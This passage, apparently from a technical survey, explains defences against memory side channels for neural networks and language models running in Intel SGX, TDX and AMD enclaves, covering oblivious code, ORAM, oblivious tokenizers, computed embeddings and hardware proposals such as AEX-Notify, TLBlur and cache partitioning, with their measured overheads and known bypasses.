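A constant cache-line trace doesn't guarantee a constant full address trace, as OpenSSL's interleaved table showed. A programmer who makes the full trace constant doesn't have to predict how finely future attackers will be able to observe addresses.

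### Choosing a value without a branch

A conditional move is a processor instruction that copies one value over another only if a condition holds. The program executes the instruction in either case, so its path through the code doesn't depend on the condition.

To compute ReLU this way, the program loads the sum z into a register, which is a storage slot inside the processor, and loads zero into another. It compares the two, conditionally copies the zero over z, and writes the result to memory. It does the final write even when z has not changed:

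| Version of ReLU | Memory accesses if z = 3 | Memory accesses if z = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | read z | read z, write z |
| Conditional move | read z, write z | read z, write z |

Both values should be in registers when the program chooses between them. Registers have no memory addresses, and the host cannot read them while protected code is running. If one value were still in memory, the choice would involve a memory access, and it would stay secret only if the processor made that access whichever value was chosen.

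*Data Oblivious ISA Extensions* (2019) describes the general method, in which the program computes both sides of a branch and then selects the correct result. Bitwise logic can replace the conditional move. If m is a string of ones when the condition holds and a string of zeros when it does not, then

result = (m AND a) OR (NOT m AND b)

gives a in the first case and b in the second. The cost depends on how much work goes into the side that the program discards. For ReLU that side is just a zero, but a routine with 11 long cases would be more expensive to convert.

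### Why the compiled program matters

Source code alone does not show whether a program is oblivious, because the instructions depend on how it is compiled. TensorFlow Lite Micro's ReLU, for example, contained a conditional jump when compiled with optimisation switched off, but not when compiled at the default setting.

In Spielman and colleagues' listings, even the version without the jump is not clearly oblivious in the full trace. Its conditional move selects the address of the larger number, not the number itself. If the program then reads from that address, the full trace depends on the secret, although the page trace would probably stay the same.

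Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) turned off compiler optimisation in *TENNOR*, their system for training neural networks in Intel TDX, to guard against branches added by the compiler. With the same setting, a compiler added a branch to TensorFlow Lite Micro's ReLU. The setting is less risky for TENNOR because its basic operations are written in assembly language, which the compiler preserves at any setting. No single compiler setting is safe for all programs, so developers need to check the compiled code, and check it again whenever they change compilers.

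### Removing the branches from a neural network

Oblivious code in machine learning goes back to *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes oblivious versions of five methods, including neural networks and decision trees, designed to let several organisations analyse their combined data without revealing it to each other. On SGX, their overheads were several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier systems that relied on cryptography instead of protected hardware.

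Ohrimenko and colleagues adapted each method by hand. *PRIVADO*, a 2018 system from Grover and colleagues, automated this for neural networks. Its converter searches the source code of the Torch framework for conditional statements. It labels the user's input, the weights and the biases as secret, then follows them through the program to find which conditions depend on them. It does not change conditions that depend only on public values, such as the number of neurons.

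The researchers inspected a sample of the remaining branches, and all of them followed the "assign-or-nothing" pattern. Such branches are simple to convert because each one either assigns a new value or keeps the existing one. The converter replaces each branch with a conditional move between registers.

Grover and colleagues timed eleven image networks as ordinary programs, inside an enclave, and inside an enclave with the branches removed. Four of them show the range:

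| Network | Ordinary program | Enclave | Enclave, oblivious | Added by obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.0 ms | 0.70 ms | 0.73 ms | 3.7% |
| VGG19 | 620 ms | 610 ms | 611 ms | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 990 ms | 1,880 ms | 1,885 ms | 0.3% |
| DenseNet | 3,080 ms | 5,600 ms | 5,639 ms | 0.7% |

On average, the protected networks took 17.18% longer than the ordinary programs, but removing the branches added only about 1%. Most of the remaining overhead came from swapping pages in and out of the enclave, which had room for about 90 megabytes. Five of the smaller networks ran faster inside the enclave than outside it, because Intel's development kit had faster versions of some standard functions.

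The memory limit has since largely disappeared. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) used an SGX server with 64 gigabytes of enclave memory. The 17.18% figure is therefore due more to the hardware of 2018 than to oblivious code. The 1% figure is still informative for networks that are mostly matrix multiplication.

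### What a comparison of traces can prove

Grover and colleagues found no differences between the converted networks' traces for different images in their datasets. A single difference would have proved that a network leaked, but finding none does not prove the networks oblivious, because the test misses any branch that no image triggers.

If a program takes a special path for one input in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random test inputs all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker who can choose inputs may also pick unusual ones.

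Grover and colleagues acknowledge that the converter can miss branches in code written in assembly language. It also analyses the framework's source code, so it could miss branches in a separate mathematical library, such as in the exponential routines used to compute sigmoid. Grover and colleagues suggest adding a monitor inside the enclave to flag any new branch before it makes the trace differ.

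A mathematical proof can cover every input but may not cover the compiled program. Qu and colleagues prove that someone who knows only TENNOR's public settings could generate a fake trace that no efficient test could distinguish from a real one. The host therefore learns nothing from a real trace that it could not have produced itself. The researchers prove this for the algorithm and do not claim it for the whole compiled program. *CacheAudit* does cover compiled code, but it was developed for programs much smaller than an AI framework.

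### Why lookups cost more than branches

A program can hide which side of a two-way branch it takes by computing both results and discarding one. The simplest way to hide which row it reads from a table of n rows is to read all n and keep one. Each read uses a fixed address, and a conditional move or a mask copies the wanted row into the result.

Scanning the whole table for each lookup works well when the table has a few hundred rows. But the embedding table of GPT-2 medium, the language model Umar and colleagues tested, has 50,257 rows and takes up 196 megabytes. Scanning it once for each token of a 256-token prompt means reading about 50 gigabytes.

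Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids the full scan by moving data around so that the addresses it reads are unrelated to the data the program wants. Path ORAM, a widely used version, stores the rows in a tree of small buckets and assigns each row to a random leaf. A lookup has four steps:

1. Find the row's current leaf in a list called the position map.
2. Read every bucket on the path from the root of the tree to that leaf.
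3. Take the wanted row and assign it to a new random leaf.
4. Write the path back, with rows placed as close to their leaves as space allows.

In a tree with eight leaves and four slots per bucket, each path has four buckets, so every lookup reads and rewrites 16 slots. If a token's row is assigned to leaf 5, the first lookup reads the path to leaf 5 and reassigns the row to a random leaf, say leaf 2. The token's next lookup then reads the path to leaf 2. The host sees two random paths and cannot tell that the token was repeated. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one bucket to each path.

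The trace now varies at random from run to run, so "the same trace" means that the probability of each trace does not depend on the secret. Comparing traces directly is no longer a useful test, because even two runs on the same input will differ. The number of lookups remains visible.

The ORAM's own bookkeeping can also leak information. In an enclave or confidential virtual machine, the host can observe which addresses the program accesses in the position map and in the stash, which holds rows that don't currently fit in the tree. The program therefore has to access both obliviously, usually by scanning them or by keeping a large position map in a smaller ORAM. Qu and colleagues call this stronger requirement double obliviousness, and it accounts for much of the overhead of ORAM in software.

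*Obelix* (2025) applies ORAM to a program's instructions as well as its data. It divides the code into uniform blocks that a host cannot tell apart, even if it interrupts the program after every instruction. It is also designed to stop leaks through visible ciphertext, which ordinary oblivious code does not address. Its generality makes it attractive for large programs that developers would rather not rewrite, but Spielman and colleagues describe the performance overhead of earlier ORAM defences for enclaves as prohibitive.

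### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

A tokenizer looks up entries by text instead of by row number, so it needs an oblivious map, which hides the key as well as the location. Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into an existing oblivious map and timed it against C++'s standard hash table on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, using an ordinary desktop processor.

The oblivious map was 52 to 369 times slower, depending on the maximum key length, but each token still took only microseconds. At an assumed 5 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take 5 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time the model takes to process it.

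All keys in the map must have the same length, and the longest token in Llama 3.2 is 128 bytes. Shorter keys save memory but exclude some tokens:

| Maximum key length | Share of tokens in a large Wikipedia sample that no longer fit |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.0002% |
| 32 bytes | 0.0018% |
| 16 bytes | 0.045% |
| 8 bytes | 10.06% |

A limit of 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, but they are so rare that losing them would hardly matter. Very short keys also increased the relative slowdown, because the tokenizer needed more lookups to assemble the same text.

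Hornetz and colleagues also considered a defence with less overhead, making the hash function random and secret so that the host cannot predict where each token is stored. They do not consider this a complete solution. A repeated word would still lead to the same address, so the host could count repetitions, which an oblivious map would hide, and perhaps guess common words from their frequency.

### Computing an embedding instead of looking it up

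After tokenization, the model looks up each token in the embedding table. Umar and colleagues compared the full scan and ORAM with a third approach, which removes the table lookup. It applies many fixed hash functions to the token's number and passes the resulting list of values through a small neural network that outputs the embedding. The arithmetic uses the same addresses for every token.

They measured GPT-2 medium inside SGX, with a 256-token prompt and one request at a time. Circuit ORAM is a variant of Path ORAM with a much smaller stash, which makes its bookkeeping cheaper to hide:

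| Method | Time to process the prompt | Time for each token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 184 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Full scan | 535 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Computed embedding | 190 ms | 38.9 ms |

From these figures, the total delay for a 128-token reply works out to about 5% for both Circuit ORAM and computed embeddings. The difference grows when the server handles several requests together, because ORAM must process lookups one after another. Umar and colleagues report a total overhead of 2% to 5% for computed embeddings and up to 12% for Circuit ORAM. ORAM also added 38% to the model's memory use, compared with 4% for computed embeddings.

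Computed embeddings have a different drawback because the developer has to retrain the model to use them. After fine-tuning, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 15.0, compared with 14.6 for a version fine-tuned with the ordinary table. Circuit ORAM leaves the model's output unchanged, so it is the easier choice for an existing model.

The slowdown is much greater for recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on, because lookups take up much of their running time. One such model took 1.6 milliseconds without protection, 23.9 milliseconds with Circuit ORAM and about 8 seconds with full scans. The best combination, which scanned small tables and computed embeddings for large ones, took 11.9 milliseconds, 7.5 times as long as the unprotected version. Umar and colleagues argue that this is fast enough for typical commercial services.

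They also estimate that hiding the choice of the most likely next token adds less than 0.4% to a language model's running time. Like Grover and colleagues, they treat sigmoid and softmax as safe because of how the functions are defined mathematically. However, their recommendation models use PyTorch and end with a sigmoid, and Spielman and colleagues found that PyTorch's sigmoid leaks. If the PyTorch versions in the two studies behave alike, the final score would be partly exposed even with every lookup hidden.

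Umar and colleagues assume that tokenization happens on the user's device. A service that tokenizes prompts in the cloud would need to protect both the tokenizer and the embedding table, since either alone could reveal the text.

### Training with hidden neuron choices

TENNOR, by Qu and colleagues, protects a harder case, in which the program uses only some of a layer's neurons for each input. It covers training, for networks whose output layer has tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Jo and colleagues showed how a host can exploit such choices during inference to recover text.

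TENNOR groups neurons into buckets using a hash function that tends to put similar neurons together, and each training example needs only certain buckets. Fetching each bucket through ORAM would hide which ones an example needs, but it would be slow. TENNOR instead collects the requests for a whole batch of examples and reads every bucket once, in a fixed order. It obliviously copies each bucket's contents to the requests that need them. It also pads the buckets to the same size and sorts the requests using a fixed sequence of comparisons.

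Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with an earlier training program that they adapted to use Path ORAM, running both inside TDX with batches of 32 examples:

| Neurons in the output layer | Path ORAM, one batch | TENNOR, one batch | One pass through the dataset with TENNOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 30,000 | 2.6 hours | 4.1 minutes | 30.5 hours |
| about 90,000 | 16 hours | 11.6 minutes | 256.5 hours |
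| 325,000 | 208 hours | 26 minutes | 24,364 hours |

TENNOR was 37 to 470 times faster in these tests with 44 threads, and at least 13 times faster with eight. But the headline reduction from 208 hours to 26 minutes is for a single batch. A full pass through the largest dataset would take about 2.8 years, so training at that scale is still impractical.

The comparison may also overstate TENNOR's advantage. The Path ORAM program ran on one thread, and in Umar and colleagues' tests, Circuit ORAM processed a prompt about 13 times faster than Path ORAM. But the Path ORAM program was not fully oblivious, and hiding its remaining leaks would have slowed it further. These figures show that an algorithm designed for one task can greatly outperform a general ORAM, but they don't measure how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training.

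TENNOR hides the values of an example's features but not which features are nonzero. If each feature stood for a word, the host could learn which words a document contained. Processing every feature, including the zeros, would hide this too, and Qu and colleagues calculate that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time.

### What remains visible

An oblivious trace still depends on public values, some of which a user or model owner may prefer to hide. The architecture determines how many times each loop runs, so the trace reveals the layer sizes. Grover et al., Umar et al. and Qu et al. all treat the architecture as public. A service that has promised to keep it secret would need additional padding.

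The length of the prompt is also visible, because the model does more work for longer prompts. With prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the exact length can reveal up to 11 bits. Padding every prompt to a multiple of 256 tokens leaves eight possible lengths, which reveal at most three bits, but the model must then process up to 255 dummy tokens.

The length of the reply is harder to hide. A language model generates one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, so the number of repetitions reveals the length. The service could always generate a fixed maximum number of tokens and discard the excess. At the speed Umar and colleagues measured, a 20-token reply would take about 1 second normally and 5.2 seconds if padded to 128 tokens. Padding the workloads of experts, as Yang and Liu did, involves a similar trade-off.

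Timing can also depend on the values being processed, as the THOR attack on Intel's matrix unit showed. Spielman and colleagues note that this may apply even to the comparison instruction in a branch-free ReLU.

A conditional move can still leak information if the host can read the ciphertext. The final write in an oblivious ReLU changes the stored number only if it was negative. On AMD processors that allow this, the host could in principle see whether any number in a 16-byte block had changed, even though the program wrote to the same addresses either way.

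## Defences that block, blur or detect the observation

Oblivious code keeps secrets out of the address trace, but programmers must write it for every sensitive part of a program. Other defences leave the program's memory accesses dependent on secrets and are designed to stop an observer from recording them clearly. Some add less than 1% to the running time, but each works only against certain channels, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed those Intel has shipped.

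### Telling an enclave that it was interrupted

An SGX enclave originally could not detect that the host had interrupted it. *AEX-Notify* (2023), by Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues at Intel and several universities, describes an extension that changed this. When the host resumes the enclave, the processor first runs a short trusted routine inside it.

Intel's version of this routine aims to stop the host from stepping through the enclave one instruction at a time. Stepping works because an interruption empties the TLB, which slows the next instruction and leaves plenty of time for a timer interrupt to arrive while it runs. The routine reads that instruction in advance and loads the pages it needs, so the instruction finishes quickly and the interrupt usually doesn't arrive during it.

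In tests, the timer hit the intended instruction about 4% of the time, or 22% when the researchers disturbed the cache. At 22%, the chance of ten hits in a row is about one in 3.8 million, and the host cannot tell which run succeeded. Resuming the enclave took 10,300 processor cycles instead of 6,500. If the host interrupts the enclave once every million cycles, the extra 3,800 cycles add less than 0.4% to the running time.

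AEX-Notify therefore removes the exact instruction counts that the weight-recovery attack on small networks relied on. It leaves page faults observable, which Constable and colleagues placed outside their scope.

*AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that approximate counts can still be useful to an attacker. The researchers used simultaneous multithreading (SMT) to run a second program on the enclave's core, which let them infer whether the trusted routine had finished. By averaging many runs, they recovered a six-character secret in eight hours, with about 3.5 million interruptions. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack took 73 interruptions and less than a second.

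Averaging works only if the secret stays the same between runs, as a model's weights do. A second method needs just one run but reliably detects only large differences between paths. It detected a path that was 32 instructions longer in 99.5% of runs, and one that was two instructions longer in 6.3%. Dutly and colleagues tested a string comparison and cryptographic code, not a neural network. Switching off SMT would make both methods harder to use. Customers can check this setting through attestation, but it applies to the whole machine, and switching SMT off reduces performance.

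### Hiding recently used pages

TLBlur, the SGX defence by Vanoverloop and colleagues, extends AEX-Notify to page faults. A modified compiler adds code that records which pages the enclave uses. After each interruption, the trusted routine loads the N most recently used pages into the TLB. The processor does not consult the page table for pages already in the TLB, so the host sees neither a fault nor a newly set accessed bit.

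In the earlier example of a secret exponent, the order of visits to pages A, B and C revealed each bit. With N = 3, the host sees only A, B, C, however long the secret is. For the image decoder libjpeg, N = 30 hid everything except the number of 8×8-pixel blocks in the image. An image of 1,600 by 1,000 pixels has 25,000 blocks, which could form 24 rectangles.

The protected programs took 2.8 times as long to run on average, assuming one interruption per million cycles. An earlier compiler-based defence copied sensitive code and data to a single area of memory. It made programs take about 700 times as long and required programmers to mark the secrets by hand.

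TLBlur still reveals the first use of each page, and it does not address cache timing. The size of the TLB also limits how much TLBlur can hide. On the test machine, the TLB covered 2,048 pages, or 8 megabytes. The Llama 3.2 vocabulary in the TDX attack filled 2,175 pages, and one expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite fills about 4,200. TLBlur could suit a small network, but it could not hide all the lookups in a vocabulary of that size, or the choice between experts. The prototype also lacks support for multiple threads and vector instructions, which AI software uses heavily.

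### Notification and fixed pages for virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines have no equivalent of AEX-Notify. Shome's *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* (2024), a forum post, proposes one called TDExit-Notify. After the host interrupts a virtual machine, a routine chosen by the customer would run before anything else. It could reload sensitive pages, or shut the machine down after too many faults. This could hide repeated page accesses, but would leave the cache-timing channel open. Nobody has built it, and only Intel could, because TDX hardware accepts only a TDX Module that Intel has signed. Vanoverloop and colleagues expect AMD would need a firmware update to offer something similar.

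A simpler proposal is to stop the host from blocking pages. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting customers mark pages whose mappings cannot change while the virtual machine is running. Many programs never need the blocking feature, but TDX has no setting to turn it off. Shome suggests a fixed memory limit for each virtual machine, so that the host would never need to take memory back.

Fixed mappings would remove the page record that the host gets by blocking pages. The three cache-line channels would remain, but the host could no longer use that record to choose which lines to check. The provider would also lose some flexibility, such as the ability to move a running virtual machine to another server. Losing the ability to reclaim memory would matter less, because large public clouds mostly give each customer a fixed amount already. Neither proposal has a working version or measured overhead.

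### Taking memory management away from the host

Intel moved TDX's second set of page tables into trusted software, but the host can still request changes. *HyperTEE* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2024) goes further by having a separate processor core with its own memory manage the enclaves' page tables and handle their page faults. The core allocates memory from a reserve to hide individual requests from the host, and when it has to move pages to disk, it chooses them at random.

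In a prototype built on a programmable chip, enclaves ran 2.0% slower on average and other programs 1.9% slower, and the extra hardware took up less than 1% of the chip's area. The design hides both page faults and page-table status bits from the host, but it leaves an enclave's own code as exposed to cache timing as it is on existing hardware.

Liu, Li and Chen propose a different hardware change in *ShieldMMU* (2025). The processor keeps a protected copy of each page's address. If the host falsely marks a page as absent, the processor detects the change, uses the protected address and continues without a fault. The check runs only when a page is marked absent, so it would apparently not stop a host that just reads the accessed bits. Liu and colleagues tested the design only in a simulator. It changes the address-translation hardware and would probably need new chips, although the paper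 describes it as easy to deploy on existing SGX processors.

### Dividing the cache

A provider can stop customers from observing each other through a shared cache by giving each customer a separate part of it. One method, page colouring, uses the fact that a page's physical address determines which cache sets it can occupy.

Suppose a cache has 2,048 sets and assigns consecutive 64-byte lines to consecutive sets. The pattern repeats every 2,048 × 64 = 131,072 bytes, or 32 pages, so pages 5 and 37 map to the same sets, while pages 5 and 6 share none. The host can give one customer only pages whose number leaves a remainder of 0 to 15 when divided by 32, and give another customer the rest. Neither customer can then push the other's data out of the cache.

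Page colouring cannot divide a first-level cache with 64 sets, because every page covers all of them. Customers need separate cores for that.

Another method divides the slots within each set. *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction* (2025) cites Intel's Cache Allocation Technology as an example of hardware that can partition a cache between virtual machines. In *Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (2021), Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that a set has too few slots to serve many customers, and that page colouring ties each customer's share of the cache to its share of memory.

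Marghera, a system from Microsoft, partitions more of the hardware, including the memory chips and the directories that track which core holds which data. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* reports overhead below 2% when each customer had a separate group of cores and its own connection to memory, and at most 4% when the system used page colouring to divide the memory instead. *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* reports that the researchers had to reverse-engineer how an AMD processor assigns addresses to these resources. Microsoft acknowledges that this would not scale to all the processors in a cloud, and is working with manufacturers on future chips.

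Marghera protects customers from each other but not from a dishonest host, because the hypervisor decides who gets which part of the cache. Confidential inference would need partitions that the hardware enforces and that customers can check through attestation.

### Flushing the cache and tagging its lines

Flushing empties a core's caches before another program can examine them. Varys, an earlier SGX defence, did this after interruptions and slowed programs by 5% to 40%, according to Vanoverloop and colleagues. It had to check repeatedly for interruptions and could miss one. Constable and colleagues suggest that AEX-Notify could trigger the flush reliably. Flushing the private caches leaves the larger shared cache exposed and does not stop an observer running on the same core at the same time.

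When the host tries to read a protected line on TDX, the result depends on whether the virtual machine's copy is in the cache. This weakness is specific to TDX and arises because the cache cannot hold two lines with the same physical address but different owners. Hornetz and colleagues propose adding the owner's identity to each line's tag, which would let both copies exist at once. Alternatively, the processor could treat every such attempt by the host as a miss, or reject it.

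Either change would remove the timing and timer-free channels, but not the alert that a virtual machine has touched a chosen line. Programs would still compete for cache sets, so Prime+Probe would remain possible. Hornetz and colleagues did not build or evaluate these changes, which would require new hardware.

### Detecting an attack

Many attacks cause extra page faults, interruptions or cache misses. Hornetz and colleagues suggest a monitor inside the virtual machine that counts these events and compares the counts with normal behaviour, but they did not test one. The preparation for their attack slowed the service for hours, so it would probably be easier to detect than the recording of a prompt, which took a fraction of a second.

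Detection is unreliable when normal behaviour varies. Constable and colleagues note that harmless bursts of interruptions can trigger false alarms. If attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the host spies on 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal requests would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which only 90 would be real.

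Attackers can also keep their activity within the normal range. Dutly and colleagues think a limit on interruptions might catch their averaging method, but their single-run method can work with at most one interruption per run. Some older detectors relied on Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions, a feature now disabled on many Intel processors.

Time limits are more promising against very slow attacks. Stepping through 1,000 instructions in a TDX virtual machine would take nearly four seconds with the latest method. Shome suggests having an outside party check that the program is making progress, and the service could add this check without new hardware.

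### Limiting queries and inputs

A limit on queries slows attackers who need to send many of their own. The table shows how long several published attacks would take with one account limited to 1,000 queries a day:

| Attacker's goal | Own queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights of the insurance network | 24,000 | 24 days |
| A complete decision tree | 55 to 20,632 | 1 hour to 21 days |
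| Locating the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in TDX | about 4,000 | 4 days |
| The same, with the researchers' proposed improvement | about 120 | 3 hours |
| Text from skipped neurons | none | no delay |

An attacker could shorten these times by opening more accounts. Once the attacker has located the vocabulary, it can record other users' prompts until the program restarts, without sending any more of its own. Query limits therefore protect weights better than they protect prompts.

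Limiting input values can prevent an attacker from triggering particular branches. The attack on the insurance network used very large inputs to push a neuron's sum above 88.7, where the exponential routine returns early. The largest published weight in one of its neurons was about 0.29. If all 11 inputs had to lie between −1 and 1, the sum for a neuron with weights no larger than that could reach at most 11 × 0.29 ≈ 3.2, plus its bias. But the routine also takes different paths below and above about 0.35 and 1.04, so the paths taken on ordinary inputs would still leak some information about the weights.

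### What Intel and AMD have shipped

Intel has made AEX-Notify available on all Xeon processors that support SGX, through platform updates for older models. Intel's development kit includes the defence against stepping by default.

TDX has a separate defence against stepping, which at first measured time to judge whether the virtual machine had made enough progress between interruptions. Researchers at the University of Lübeck defeated it by lowering the processor's clock speed. Intel rated the problem as low severity in its October 2024 announcement, *TDXDown*, and released an update that counts instructions instead. It declined to block a second technique, which infers how many instructions the virtual machine has executed, because it considered that outside the feature's purpose. A different team later found a way to predict the random numbers the revised defence uses, and Intel has announced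 plans to fix that.

Intel has not announced a comparable fix for page blocking or the cache-line channels. In its 2026 response to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel left the solution to software developers, and AMD's response to them also offered no hardware or firmware change. The Zen 5 features mentioned earlier address other leaks.

### Compared with oblivious code

These defences differ in who has to act and in which observer they work against:

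| Defence | Who must act | Observer | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX-Notify | Intel and the enclave's developer | host | shipped |
| TLBlur | the enclave's developer | host | research prototype on existing processors |
| TDExit-Notify | Intel and the customer | host | proposed, not built |
| Fixed page mappings in TDX | Intel | host | proposed, not built |
| HyperTEE | chip manufacturer | host | prototype on a programmable chip |
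| ShieldMMU | chip manufacturer | host | simulated |
| Marghera | cloud provider | co-tenant | research prototype on one processor |
| Owner tags in TDX's cache | Intel | host | proposed, not built |
| Monitor inside a TDX virtual machine | the service's developer | host | proposed, not tested |
| Oblivious code | the program's developer | host and co-tenant | available for some operations |

Hardware defences are attractive mainly because one manufacturer can protect many programs without anyone rewriting them. A company that needs protection today cannot change the TDX Module or the cache, but it can replace its own tokenizer.

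A truly oblivious program is protected against any record of its addresses, whereas AEX-Notify makes only one kind of measurement unreliable. How well it does so depends on settings such as SMT. Cache partitioning can offer a stronger guarantee, but only for the parts of the processor it divides, and only if whoever controls the partitions is honest.

The difference matters most when researchers find a new channel. TDX already had defences against page-table access and stepping, but Hornetz and colleagues got around both with page blocking and cache-line measurements. An oblivious tokenizer would have revealed nothing about the words through those channels, even if its developer hadn't known the channels existed.

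Oblivious code does not protect against channels that depend on stored values instead of addresses, but a hardware defence can. On AMD's hardware, for example, the host could see the ciphertext, which defeated the full database scan that Zhang and colleagues tested. TDX blocks that channel by hiding the ciphertext from the host.
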